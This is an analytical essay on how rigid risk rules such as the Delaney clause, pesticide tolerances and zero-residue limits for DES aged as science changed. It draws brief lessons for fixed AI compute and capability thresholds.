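# Rigid risk rules that outlived their evidence, and what they imply for fixed AI thresholds

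## Why regulators bind themselves, and when a rule has outlived its evidence

A precommitment is a decision that makes it harder to choose differently later. Legislators precommit on risk when they write a numerical limit or a ban into law and give officials no discretion to depart from it. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that regulators could not approve the cosmetic dye Orange No. 17 because it caused cancer in laboratory animals, even though government scientists had calculated that its users' lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion.

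This kind of trouble arises when knowledge changes but the text of a rule does not. Six older rules lasted long enough to show what can happen: the ban on cancer-causing food additives, zero-tolerance limits on residues in food, the gold standard, radiation dose limits, the lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, and limits on workplace chemicals. Fixed thresholds for artificial intelligence are more recent. Some laws attach duties to any model trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, and some developers have promised to have particular safeguards in place before a model reaches a stated capability. These thresholds are too new to have much of a record, so the older rules are the best guide to how they may age.

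### Rules, standards and proxies

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers set it in advance. An instruction to the police to "ensure safe driving" is a standard, because the officer works out at the roadside what it requires.

Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that a rule is more than good advice because it is an entrenched generalisation. Lawmakers start from a purpose, such as keeping irresponsible drivers off the road. They cannot examine every driver's character, so they set a minimum age of sixteen, which they can check. Age here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger. The age limit is over-inclusive, because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive,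 because it lets reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign has the same defects, because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, on a literal reading, admits a bear.

A rule is entrenched when officials follow its generalisation even in cases where doing so fails to serve the rule's purpose. If an official may set aside the age limit whenever it conflicts with its purpose, the limit is only a rule of thumb. Schauer allows for positions in between. He thinks American law mostly treats its rules as strong presumptions, so a judge applies the rule unless a quick look turns up a glaring reason not to. Rules that forbid even that quick look cause the most trouble when knowledge changes.

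A rule's premise is the factual belief that justified adopting it. A rule that relies on a proxy rests on two beliefs, that the danger exists and that the proxy tracks it. Either belief can become false while the other remains true. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil suits worth more than twenty dollars, a threshold set in 1791. The case for having juries decide serious disputes has changed little, but twenty dollars no longer identifies a serious dispute.

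### The case for tying one's own hands

The economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why discretion can do worse than a rule, even though an official with discretion can follow the rule when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. A government that decides each question as it arises will announce that it does not intend to protect the plain, but builders will not believe it, because they can see that it will want to protect the houses once they exist. So they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. Building the levees is the correct choice at that point, but the result is still worse than an empty plain. This problem is called time inconsistency. The policy that is best in advance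 is no longer best when it is time to carry it out, and other people foresee this. A law against building on the plain solves the problem, provided the government cannot easily repeal it.

The mathematics is short. Let the government choose policies π₁ and π₂ in two periods, let the public respond with x₁ and x₂ according to the functions X₁ and X₂, and let S be social welfare. When the second period arrives, x₁ lies in the past, so a government with discretion picks π₂ to satisfy

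$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

A government that could plan the whole sequence at the start, and hold to it, would satisfy a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

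The extra term accounts for how builders respond to the policy they expect. It multiplies the effect of expected later policy on earlier behaviour by the effect of that behaviour on welfare. If either effect is zero, the two conditions are the same and discretion does not reduce welfare. Otherwise, a government with discretion leaves the term out when it chooses its policy, because the houses have already been built by then.

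Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In the models they discuss, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government free to choose each year is tempted to inflate a little more than expected, the public learns to expect that, and the country ends up with high inflation and no lower unemployment. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) offers a modern counterpart to the flood-plain example. It models developers and residents deciding where to build and live while the Indonesian government proposes a sea wall. In the model, expected protection keeps them on the coast and limits migration inland even over the long run. This is a modeled result for a proposed wall, but it suggests that the effect could be large.

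The argument also applies to risk regulation. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer, applies it to bank safety rules, and product safety has the same structure. A regulator who promises to withdraw any product that turns out to be harmful will have reason to relent once the factory is built and customers depend on the product. A manufacturer who foresees this leniency has less reason to test early. But a chemical's toxicity doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, so time inconsistency justifies binding a regulator only to the extent that people act on what they expect the regulator to do later.

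Schauer offers another reason, which applies even if the public doesn't act strategically. Officials make mistakes, and a procedure that gets six decisions in a thousand wrong is better than one that gets ten wrong, even if an official on the spot could have seen that the six were plainly foolish. An official might try to allow for her own fallibility case by case, but she may underestimate it, so it can be reasonable for her to give up the choice in advance. Schauer doesn't think this settles the matter for every official in every setting, and he suspects that people often overrate the danger of official error. Kydland and Prescott, by contrast, say that their case doesn't rest on policymakers being "stupid or evil".

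Someone other than the person a rule constrains has to hold the power to change it. Schauer imagines Congress deciding that thirty-five is a better minimum age for senators than the Constitution's thirty. Even if Congress were right about maturity, most people would say it had exceeded its authority. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough for anyone to see a deviation and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after a two-year delay.

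All of this reasoning takes the facts as fixed. Kydland and Prescott make their point about policymakers who already know the size and timing of their policies' effects. Schauer's six and ten are error rates at a single time, and a rule that made six mistakes in a thousand when it was new may make thirty a generation later. An official who then reports that the evidence has changed may be right, or she may be giving in to the pressure the rule was meant to resist. A rule rigid enough to stop her from giving in will also stop her when she is right.

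### How long a rule stays worth having

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two dangers trade off. Suppose that under discretion society loses 10 units of welfare every year because lobbyists pressure officials and officials make errors. Under a fixed rule, the loss is only 2 units in year 0, when the rule fits the facts well, but it grows by 2 units each year as the facts change.

| Year | Loss this year, rule | Loss this year, discretion | Total so far, rule | Total so far, discretion |
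|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 6 | 14 | 10 | 56 | 70 |
| 8 | 18 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 132 | 110 |

The yearly losses are equal in year 4, but the cumulative losses are not equal until year 8, when each reaches 90 units. Between those years, the rule is already the worse policy for the future, though a defender can still truthfully point to its lower cumulative losses.

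If legislators refit the rule to the facts every *k* years, bringing the loss back down to 2 each time, the average yearly loss is *k* + 1. With a revision every four years, it is 5, half the loss under discretion. With a revision every nine years it is 10, no better than discretion, and with one every twenty years it is 21. Whether the rule is better than discretion therefore depends on how soon legislators can revise it.

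But each revision gives the lobbies another chance to influence the rule. If a revision adds 16 units of loss, the best interval is still four years, but the average loss rises to 9. At 20 units or more, no schedule in whole years does better than discretion. A legislature that wants the benefits of a rule therefore needs a way of revising it that is quick and hard to capture, though each requirement makes the other harder to meet.

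The steady drift is an assumption, but a natural one. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, Callander and Martin (2025) use "policy decay" to mean that a fixed policy fits a changing world less and less well, as when twentieth-century copyright laws are applied to the training of large language models. In their formal model, decay arrives each period in a random amount, which can be large or zero, and accumulates until legislators remove it. The straight line in the example is the average path of such a process. In the model, legislators may not repair a policy even when every party would be better off if they did, because voters blame the party in power for the decay and the opposition can gain by blocking the fix. The model doesn't establish how fast a particular rule decays, and a rule's premise may hold for a century or fail within a year because somebody invents a better test.

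### Deciding whether a rule has outlived its evidence

Four questions make very different rules comparable:

1. What was the premise when lawmakers adopted the rule?
2. Did the premise fail, and if so when?
3. What did the rule cost after that?
4. What finally changed it?

The revision lag is the time between the failure of a rule's premise and the change of the rule, and the answer to the second question sets its start date. That date is often unclear because scientific opinion seldom changes in a single day. The most useful marker is usually when the responsible agency or its own advisers conceded that the old belief was wrong. The third question covers only the costs that came after the premise failed, minus any harm the rule still prevented. A rule that was wasteful from its first day is badly drafted, which is a different fault from brittleness. A brittle rule cannot adjust when its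 premise fails, so it becomes costly or absurd, or the government drops it outright.

Cost is usually the hardest of these to measure, which is why this report includes the gold standard. It is the best-measured case of costly adherence to a fixed rule, because many countries left gold at different times in the 1930s and economists can compare what followed. Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke's *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (2024) makes this comparison with more than 230,000 observations. No one has comparable data on an obsolete limit for a solvent or a food dye. Governments that tied their currencies to gold were also binding themselves, though not to guard against a physical hazard. Kydland and Wynne's *Alternative Monetary Constitutions and the Quest for Price Stability* interprets monetary standards in general as attempts to overcome time inconsistency.

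The second question, when a rule has outlived its evidence, causes the most confusion because people use the phrase for situations that have little in common. In one, new facts refute the rule's premise. The law against building on a flood plain, for example, might rest on a survey showing that the river floods every few years. If engineers later divert the river, and decades of readings show that the water no longer reaches the plain, the ban keeps restricting building without making anyone safer.

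Suppose instead that hydrologists disagree about whether the new channel would hold in an extreme flood. The ban's premise is then in dispute, and the ban may be either excessive or a worthwhile precaution. We can't measure a revision lag, because the premise may still be true.

Or suppose the river hasn't changed, but the town has grown and the plain is the last open land nearby. A building ban that inconvenienced nobody for thirty years now blocks valuable houses. The rule has only now begun to constrain anyone, and lawmakers adopted it for exactly this situation, in which people would profit from breaking it.

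Once a ban begins to restrict landowners, they have every reason to claim that its premise has collapsed, and occasionally they will be right. We can check this by asking whether anyone has learned something new about the river since the ban took effect. A rise in land prices is not evidence about the river. It may still be a good reason to change the law, but lawmakers could have foreseen the rise, and may have bound themselves because they did.

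## The Delaney clause: no cancer risk allowed in food additives

In 1958 the US Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new food additive was safe before selling it. Under the law's Delaney clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, an additive cannot "be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals that eat it, or if it is found to do so in other "tests which are appropriate for the evaluation of the safety of food additives". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a test was appropriate and whether the additive caused the tumours. If both are true, it has to refuse approval, no matter how small the risk or how useful the product.

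In 1960 Congress enacted a nearly identical ban for colour additives, covering dyes in food, drugs and cosmetics, and in 1968 it enacted another for drugs given to livestock. The livestock version lets farmers use a cancer-causing drug if approved tests find no residue of it in the meat. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, points out that the original food clause applies only to "food additives" as the law defines them. The definition leaves out pesticides on raw crops, ingredients that the government had approved before 1958, and anything that experts generally recognise as safe.

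### The beliefs behind the ban

A pesticide called Aramite prompted the clause. The FDA had allowed small amounts of it in food while knowing that it was a carcinogen, according to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a ruling on the clause by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Delaney complained that this had opened the door to carcinogens in food, and he wanted the door "slammed shut and locked". The FDA's parent department at first thought the clause unnecessary because it did not expect to call any carcinogen safe. It dropped its objection after a revised text confirmed that its scientists would still interpret the animal tests.

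The ban seemed likely to affect few substances because people thought carcinogens were rare. In 1957 W. C. Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who wanted to forbid carcinogenic additives, could name only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminants as likely targets.

Supporters also believed that nobody could identify a safe dose. Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told a House committee in 1960 that "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" how to find one. He argued that if science cannot separate a safe dose from a dangerous one, an official who approves a small dose is guessing, so the clause doesn't prevent any decision she could have made well. The committee had also heard from scientists who disagreed and wanted expert panels to be free to approve minute amounts. It rejected their proposal because the change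 would weaken the ban.

The clause also assumes that tumours in laboratory animals are a proxy for cancer in people, an assumption that drew less argument at the time. Merrill notes that all but one of the recognised human carcinogens also cause cancer in animals, while hundreds of animal carcinogens have no confirmed effect in humans. A ban based on animal tests will therefore miss few human carcinogens, but it may ban many substances that are harmless to people.

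Flemming foresaw that the science might change. He promised that his department would ask Congress for authority to set safe levels once it had a sound basis for them, and he thought elected representatives should examine the evidence themselves. The D.C. Circuit later treated this as the House committee's own plan if its premise proved false. The procedure for revising the clause was therefore to pass another law.

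### What scientists learned afterwards

Testing programmes in the 1960s and 1970s overturned the belief that carcinogens were rare. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Merrill cites a count by the biochemist Bruce Ames in which 60 per cent of about 200 chemicals tested by the National Cancer Institute were carcinogenic, though Ames acknowledged that testers tend to pick suspicious chemicals first. Researchers also found carcinogens throughout the natural food supply, including in mouldy peanuts and on the charred surface of grilled meat. Meanwhile, chemists could detect ever smaller traces, so more substances counted as additives.

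The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed nearly a third of cancers to diet but no more than 1 per cent to chemical additives, including pesticides. Samuel Epstein and several co-signatories accused Ames of playing down the risks of synthetic chemicals and overstating those of natural ones. Merrill nonetheless describes a consensus among public health experts that synthetic chemicals in food caused little human cancer.

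Toxicologists did not find a safe dose for carcinogens in general, but they developed quantitative risk assessment, a method for estimating the risk from a given dose. They feed rodents large doses, fit a curve to the tumour rates, extend the curve down to the doses that people receive, and combine the result with an estimate of how many people take in how much. They make assumptions where data are missing, and changing one assumption can change the answer tenfold or more.

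Anyone who accepted Flemming's premise in 1960 could still accept it in the 1980s, because a risk of one in a billion is still a risk. But he had concluded from it that officials had no basis for judging small doses, and by the 1980s they had a rough basis for doing so.

### Saccharin, an impurity and two dyes

*Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) defends the clause by quoting a 1973 remark by Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, that the clause was a perfectly rational guideline until the day it forced the government to ban something with great benefits. That day came in 1977, when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after high doses gave rats bladder tumours. Americans had used saccharin since the early 1900s, diabetics relied on it, and no other calorie-free sweetener was on the US market at the time.

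Congress blocked the ban within the year by imposing an eighteen-month moratorium, which it renewed repeatedly. It also required saccharin products to carry a warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. Later research traced the rat tumours to changes in the urine that do not occur in people. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress repealed the warning requirement.

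With hindsight Congress was right, but it could not have known that in 1977, when the newest evidence indicated danger. Congress acted because the rule had begun to deprive millions of voters of something they wanted.

Most products had no such constituency, and for those the FDA looked for ways around the clause. Merrill reports that by 1988 the agency had relied on it only four times to keep a substance out of food. The FDA held that industrial pollutants in fish were not "food additives", because they served no purpose in the food. When tests in the late 1970s suggested that nitrite, a common meat preservative, might cause cancer, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture asked the attorney general whether they could phase it out instead of banning it. The attorney general told them that they alone could decide whether nitrite was a carcinogen, but that if they decided it was, only Congress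 could allow its continued use. The agencies later concluded that the evidence was too weak to act on.

The FDA's "constituents" policy of 1982 was a more durable way around the clause. The dye Green No. 5 contains about 0.5 to 2.5 parts per million of p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals, but the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. The FDA reasoned that the clause applies to the additive and not to each impurity in it, so it could use risk assessment to judge the impurity under the ordinary safety standard. In *Scott v. FDA* (1984) the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed. The reading fits the statute's words, since nobody had found that the "additive" induced cancer. Oddly, though, it lets the FDA approve a dye containing a trace of a carcinogen but not a dye that is itself an equally weak carcinogen.

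The FDA tried to remove that oddity in August 1986. It approved two dyes for cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin, while conceding that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. They were Orange No. 17, with its risk of at most one in 19 billion, and Red No. 19, whose lifetime risk government scientists put at no more than one in nine million. The FDA claimed an inherent power to make a de minimis exception for risks too small to matter, and proposed to use it for any lifetime risk below one in a million.

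In *Public Citizen v. Young*, the D.C. Circuit accepted the risk estimates but still ruled against the FDA. The judges noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of mould toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk. Even Red No. 19 carries only a ninth of that risk. American courts normally presume that an agency may ignore trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and the judges concluded that it had been here. A neighbouring provision told the FDA to weigh many factors for every hazard other than cancer, so Congress knew how to grant discretion and had withheld it. The House committee had also considered something close to the FDA's proposal in 1960 and rejected it.

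The judges could also see why a sensible legislature might have adopted such a rule. Cancer frightened people, Delaney had said that colours offered nothing except "eye appeal", and Congress could change the rule if it worked badly. The best argument they saw against the clause was that it might make people less safe. A manufacturer who cannot use a dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million may switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and carries a risk of one in 10 million. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had pointed this out to the legislators. They ended by telling the FDA to take the matter to Congress, saying that the moment to do so "may well have arrived" but that the court could not "provide the desired escape".

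Merrill's account complicates the case for flexibility. A congressional committee found that the FDA's commissioner and staff were at first unwilling to approve the dyes on this theory, and the White House budget office appears to have played a significant and perhaps decisive part in changing their minds. The Justice Department reportedly pressed the commissioner to take back his statement that the dyes induced cancer. Precommitments are meant to keep officials from giving in to this kind of political pressure, but the officials who gave in here were, as far as anyone can tell, right about the risk.

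### The Delaney paradox

The clause caused its greatest trouble with pesticides, which Congress had hardly discussed when it passed the food additive law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over pesticide limits from the FDA in 1970, sets a "tolerance", a maximum legal residue, for each pesticide on each crop. Bauer (1997), in *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, traces how one line about additives came to control what farmers could spray:

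1. For raw crops, a 1954 law told regulators to protect public health while considering the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". They could accept some cancer risk in return for a benefit.
2. A processed food could lawfully contain the same residue, provided its concentration was no higher than the tolerance for the raw crop.
3. Drying, milling or juicing can concentrate a residue. Above the raw tolerance, the law treated the residue as a food additive, and the Delaney clause forbade it if the pesticide was a carcinogen.
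4. A farmer who sprays tomatoes may not know whether they will end up in a salad or in ketchup. So the EPA adopted a "coordination policy" of refusing the raw tolerance whenever it could not grant the processed one.
5. Without a tolerance, the EPA would not register the pesticide for use on that crop at all.

The outcome depended on whether processing concentrated a chemical, which has little to do with how dangerous the chemical is. Cross, in *The Consequences of Consensus*, repeats an example about two apple pesticides that do the same job. Pesticide X is the stronger carcinogen but does not concentrate in any apple product. Pesticide Y is a weaker carcinogen but concentrates slightly. The clause could force the EPA to ban Y. Growers would then switch to X, and the cancer risk would rise.

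The clause also favored older pesticides. The EPA had approved many of them before anyone tested them well, and cancelling an approval required evidence that was hard to assemble. Companies with new products had to submit modern tests, which were more likely to reveal a slight cancer risk. As James Wilson explained in the magazine Resources, the agency therefore turned away apparently safer products while riskier ones stayed on the market.

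The National Research Council studied the problem at the EPA's request, and its report, *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), called it the Delaney paradox. The council could estimate the dietary cancer risk from 28 of the 53 pesticides that the EPA knew or suspected to cause tumours. It then calculated the effects of four possible rules. Bauer reports the 51 per cent figure from the body of the study.

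| Rule | What it applies to | Estimated cancer risk removed | Tolerances revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | All foods | 100% | 100% |
| Zero risk | Processed foods and the crops they come from | 55% | 51% |
| At most one in a million | All foods | 98% | 32% |
| At most one in a million | Processed foods, with their crops revoked too | 35% | Fewest of the four |

The rules behind the 98 and 55 per cent figures differ in the foods they cover as well as the risk they allow. Reformers quoted the comparison because it seemed to show that a more lenient rule would save more lives. But the 55 per cent comes from a rule that ignores meat, milk and the many fruits and vegetables that have no processed form, which together account for about 45 per cent of the estimated risk. Among rules that cover all foods, moving from zero risk to one in a million lowers the risk reduction by 2 percentage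 points and spares 68 per cent of the tolerances. Among rules that cover only processed foods, the same move lowers it by 20 points. The clause therefore removed so little risk because its reach was narrow, and it would have banned so many products that posed almost no risk because it insisted on zero.

The figures are also less certain than they appear. The council assumed that every residue was at its legal maximum, used potency figures from EPA scientists that nobody had formally peer reviewed, and left out the benefits of pesticides. It told readers to focus on the general pattern. It also counted every carcinogenic residue in processed food as banned, when the clause banned only those that became concentrated during processing, so 55 per cent probably overstates the clause's effect.

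### From a one-in-a-million policy to a new law

In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would disregard cancer risks below one in a million in processed food. It knew about the D.C. Circuit's ruling on dyes but hoped that food additives would be treated differently, because the judges had confined their decision to colours. Environmental and consumer groups asked the agency to revoke several tolerances. It refused to do so for four pesticides, including benomyl on raisins and tomato products and trifluralin in mint oils, and the dispute led to the case *Les v. Reilly*.

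The Ninth Circuit called the clause "clear and mandatory". The EPA argued that Congress had never meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly. The judges replied that the main reason for the clause had been the approval of Aramite, a pesticide, and that Congress had amended the surrounding law several times without changing the strict interpretation. They acknowledged that the EPA considered its proposed system more enlightened, but said that only Congress could adopt it.

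Bills to do so already existed. Senator Edward Kennedy had introduced one in 1989 that set a one-in-a-million limit for both raw and processed food. It stalled because the Bush administration also wanted the EPA to weigh benefits and to stop states from setting stricter limits. Both sides were ready to give up zero risk, but they disagreed about what should replace it. The ruling made that disagreement matter more, because the EPA could no longer soften the clause by interpretation. In a 1994 settlement of a separate lawsuit, the agency agreed to a timetable for reviewing every pesticide that might violate the clause.

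A second National Research Council report, in 1993, warned that existing methods might underestimate the risks of pesticides to infants and children. This gave industry and environmental groups a basis for a compromise. Farm and food companies wanted to get rid of the clause, environmental groups wanted stronger protection for children, and the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 gave both sides what they wanted. The House passed it 417 to 0, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent.

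The act removed pesticide residues from the legal definition of "food additive", so the clause no longer applied to them. For them, it set a single standard across raw and processed food, "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to the pesticide. For carcinogens with no known safe dose, Congress expected the EPA to read this as a lifetime risk of about one in a million. According to FoodReview, a US Department of Agriculture magazine, the act also required the EPA to add a tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data showed that a different margin would protect them, and to re-examine more than 9,000 existing tolerances within ten years. The EPA could still weigh benefits when it reviewed an old carcinogenic pesticide, but it could allow no more than twice the usual lifetime risk.

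By the time of the council's 1987 study, the government's advisers had said that zero risk was the wrong test for pesticides. Congress changed the rule nine years later.

### The case for the clause, and the size of the harm

Newspapers reported in 1996 that Congress had repealed the Delaney clause. Turner, a consumer lawyer, replied that it had not, since the bans on carcinogenic additives, colours and animal drugs all remained. A separate bill to soften them had died in committee. He also argued that the EPA had largely created the paradox itself, because the clause banned residues of a carcinogenic pesticide in processed food only when they exceeded the tolerance for the raw food. The agency could have raised that tolerance to cover a processed residue it considered harmless, or processors could have lowered the residue. In 1994 a group of chemical companies persuaded the EPA that modern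 processing, which includes washing, left less of the fungicide mancozeb on raisins than on fresh grapes, so no special approval was necessary.

Bauer confirms part of this. The FDA had earlier looked only at whether a residue exceeded the raw tolerance, but the EPA required a separate approval whenever the residue concentrated at all. The coordination policy was also the EPA's own choice. Turner's remedy of raising raw tolerances is less convincing. It would have loosened the legal limit on fresh produce to get around a ban that applied to processed food, and the residues in *Les v. Reilly* did exceed the raw limits.

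His deeper argument is about who should decide. Under the clause, scientists determine whether a chemical causes cancer in animals, and elected representatives determine whether to accept that risk. Better risk assessment does not refute this argument, because it doesn't settle who should make the second decision. The argument's weakness is that discretion shifted to the scientific finding itself. Merrill suspects that the FDA was quicker to find cancer in tests of new additives than in tests of familiar ones, and Congress can spot an open exception more easily than a policy judgment hidden in a laboratory finding.

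The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation that supported the 1996 act, thought both sides had exaggerated the clause's importance. EWG's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* estimates that the clause affected perhaps 80 of some 8,000 food uses of pesticides, because most residues stay level or fall when factories process food. That count is close to the roughly 80 tolerances on the EPA's list of February 1993. The estimate leaves out much of what the clause might have covered as testing continued. The National Research Council had found another 778 processed foods with no set limits for the suspect pesticides that farmers could use, and it expected residues to concentrate in many of them.

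Growers predicted heavy losses. Cross reports testimony from 1995 that potato farmers would lose the only two fungicides that controlled an epidemic of blight, that weeds would cost peanut growers about $18 million a year, and that disease would cost Florida's orange growers $14 million. The California Farm Bureau had sounded less alarmed just after *Les v. Reilly*. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the state's processed crops made little use of the four pesticides and that growers could probably find substitutes, though they worried about what might come next.

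The ban hardly took effect, so nobody found out who was right about the losses forecast in the testimony. According to Turner, the EPA had issued final revocations for only three sets of tolerances when the 1996 act passed. FoodReview reports that the agency withdrew both its final and its proposed revocations that September.

The best-documented harm came from keeping less dangerous pesticides off the market. According to the council, the EPA had used the clause to refuse weak carcinogens on certain crops, but by 1987 it had never used it to revoke an existing tolerance. Some pesticides remained in use at an estimated cancer risk of one in 10,000, a hundred times the level that the EPA later proposed to ignore. The refusals protected the market share of older, more dangerous products. The agency also spent years asking whether a chemical was a carcinogen at all, when it might have asked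 how much cancer it caused. No one has counted the resulting cases, and they would be hard to detect because roughly one in four Americans gets cancer anyway. An added risk of one in a million raises that figure from 0.25 to 0.250001.

### Red No. 3

The Delaney clause for colour additives continued to apply as Congress wrote it. The dye Red No. 3 had permanent approval for food from 1969, but its approval for cosmetics was still provisional in 1987, when the D.C. Circuit let the FDA take more time to study it. In 1990 the agency ended the cosmetic uses under the Delaney clause because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. It still allowed the dye in food, even though the same clause applied there and people ingest the dye that way.

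Consumer groups petitioned the FDA in 2022 to revoke its remaining approvals of Red No. 3, for food and for drugs taken by mouth, and the agency did so in January 2025. The FDA said that the tumours came from a hormonal process particular to the rats, that studies in people and other animals had not shown the effect, and that the evidence did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk. The Delaney clause still required the revocation because it covers any additive that induces cancer "in man or animal", which includes rats.

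This is a more serious problem than the one with Orange No. 17. That dye's risk was tiny but possibly real, so a cautious person might still want to avoid it. With Red No. 3, according to the FDA, tumours in these rats are not evidence of a cancer risk in people, so the proxy itself had failed. Still, the ban's drawbacks are modest. The dye only adds colour, other red dyes exist, and California had already voted to ban it from food from the start of 2027. The federal order gives food manufacturers until January 15, 2027, to stop using it, and drug makers until January 2028.

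Flemming promised in 1960 that the government would return to Congress when the science improved. In 1986 the FDA announced that it could tell a trivial cancer risk from a serious one, and the judges who overruled it a year later came close to inviting Congress to act. When the agency revoked its approval of Red No. 3, thirty-eight years after the 1986 announcement, the colour clause still had no exception for trivial risks or for tumours that only rats get.

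## Zero-tolerance limits that tightened as detection improved

A zero-tolerance limit becomes stricter as detection improves, even if the law stays the same. No chemist can show that a piece of meat contains none of a drug. She can report only that any amount present is below the detection limit, the smallest amount that her method can reliably find. An inspector who enforces a zero limit therefore rejects whatever the laboratory can detect. When the laboratory buys a better instrument, he starts rejecting food that would have passed a year earlier, although the food is no dirtier. The rule uses detectability as a proxy for danger, but the level of danger that detectability indicates changes as instruments improve. The level of danger indicated by a fixed amount of training compute can also change when developers learn to get more from each operation.

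*Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978) repeats a newspaper's figures showing that the smallest amount chemists could detect fell from 50 parts per million in 1958 to parts per trillion twenty years later, a roughly millionfold improvement. The 1958 figure is too crude to hold for every substance, since by 1963 the government had an official test that could detect a potent hormone at 2 parts per billion.

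Figures for single chemicals are more reliable. Chemists could detect acrylonitrile, an ingredient of some plastics, at 10 parts per billion in 1977 and at 0.1 two years later. Routine inspection methods improved more slowly. The USDA Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Determination and Confirmation of Diethylstilbestrol (DES) and Zeranol by GC/MS* (2004) describes a method for the hormone DES that works down to 0.5 parts per billion, making it only four times as sensitive as the 1963 test. But it can also confirm which hormone it has found, which the older test could do only above about 10 parts per billion.

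### The same residues under four detection limits

An invented example isolates the effect of the instrument. Suppose that residues of a drug follow a lognormal distribution across meat samples, which means that the logarithms of the concentrations form a bell curve. The median is 1 part per billion and the geometric standard deviation is 10, so about two-thirds of samples contain between 0.1 and 10 parts per billion. Let *L* be the detection limit in parts per billion and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

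$$\text{share of samples found positive}=1-\Phi(\log_{10}L),$$

$$\text{share of all residue in those samples}=\Phi(\ln 10-\log_{10}L).$$

| Detection limit (parts per billion) | Samples found positive | Share of all residue in those samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 16% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Contamination is the same in every row, but under a zero limit, the share of meat samples that are illegal rises from one in several hundred to nearly all.

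If the drug's harm is proportional to the dose, the last column also gives the share of the harm that inspectors prevent by rejecting every positive sample. Lowering the detection limit from 1,000 to 10 parts per billion is well worth it, because that share rises from 24 to 90 per cent. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.01 parts per billion adds only about one percentage point and nearly doubles the rejections. The numbers depend on the spread I assumed, but the pattern is common wherever a few samples contain most of the residue.

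### DES in cattle

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that makes cattle and sheep gain weight faster on less feed. The FDA first approved it for feed in 1954, after tests on mice found no residue in meat from animals that had gone 48 hours without the drug. Because DES causes cancer in animals, the Delaney clause kept new DES feeds off the market from 1958, but some companies with earlier approvals kept selling theirs. In 1962 Congress added an exception for livestock, the "DES proviso", which applies only if an FDA-approved test finds "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs.

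Legislators had debated what might happen when tests improved, as the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's opinion *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) recounts. Representative Leonor Sullivan reminded her colleagues that the government had once spent $10 million taking hormone-treated chickens off the market after officials learned that their skin contained residues. She moved to strike the exception and lost on a voice vote. Manufacturers feared the reverse, that officials would use more sensitive tests to cancel existing approvals. Flemming had told Congress in 1960 that his department planned no "never-ending search for more and more delicate methods of analysis" and would change a test only when new science clearly showed the need.

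The official test of 1963 had two parts. Technicians fed liver from treated animals to immature mice and weighed the mice's uteruses, which oestrogen enlarges. This could detect oestrogen at 2 parts per billion but couldn't identify which oestrogen it was. To identify DES, they used paper chromatography, which separates chemicals by how far they travel along a sheet of paper. This required a concentration of about 10 parts per billion. The procedure usually took more than two weeks, and by then the meat had normally gone to market.

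In 1971 the Department of Agriculture began testing carcasses with a faster and apparently more sensitive method and found DES residues in beef livers. A later study with radioactively labelled implants found residues 120 days after implantation. The FDA withdrew its approval of DES feed in August 1972 and of implants in April 1973, while saying it had no reason to believe the implants were a public health hazard.

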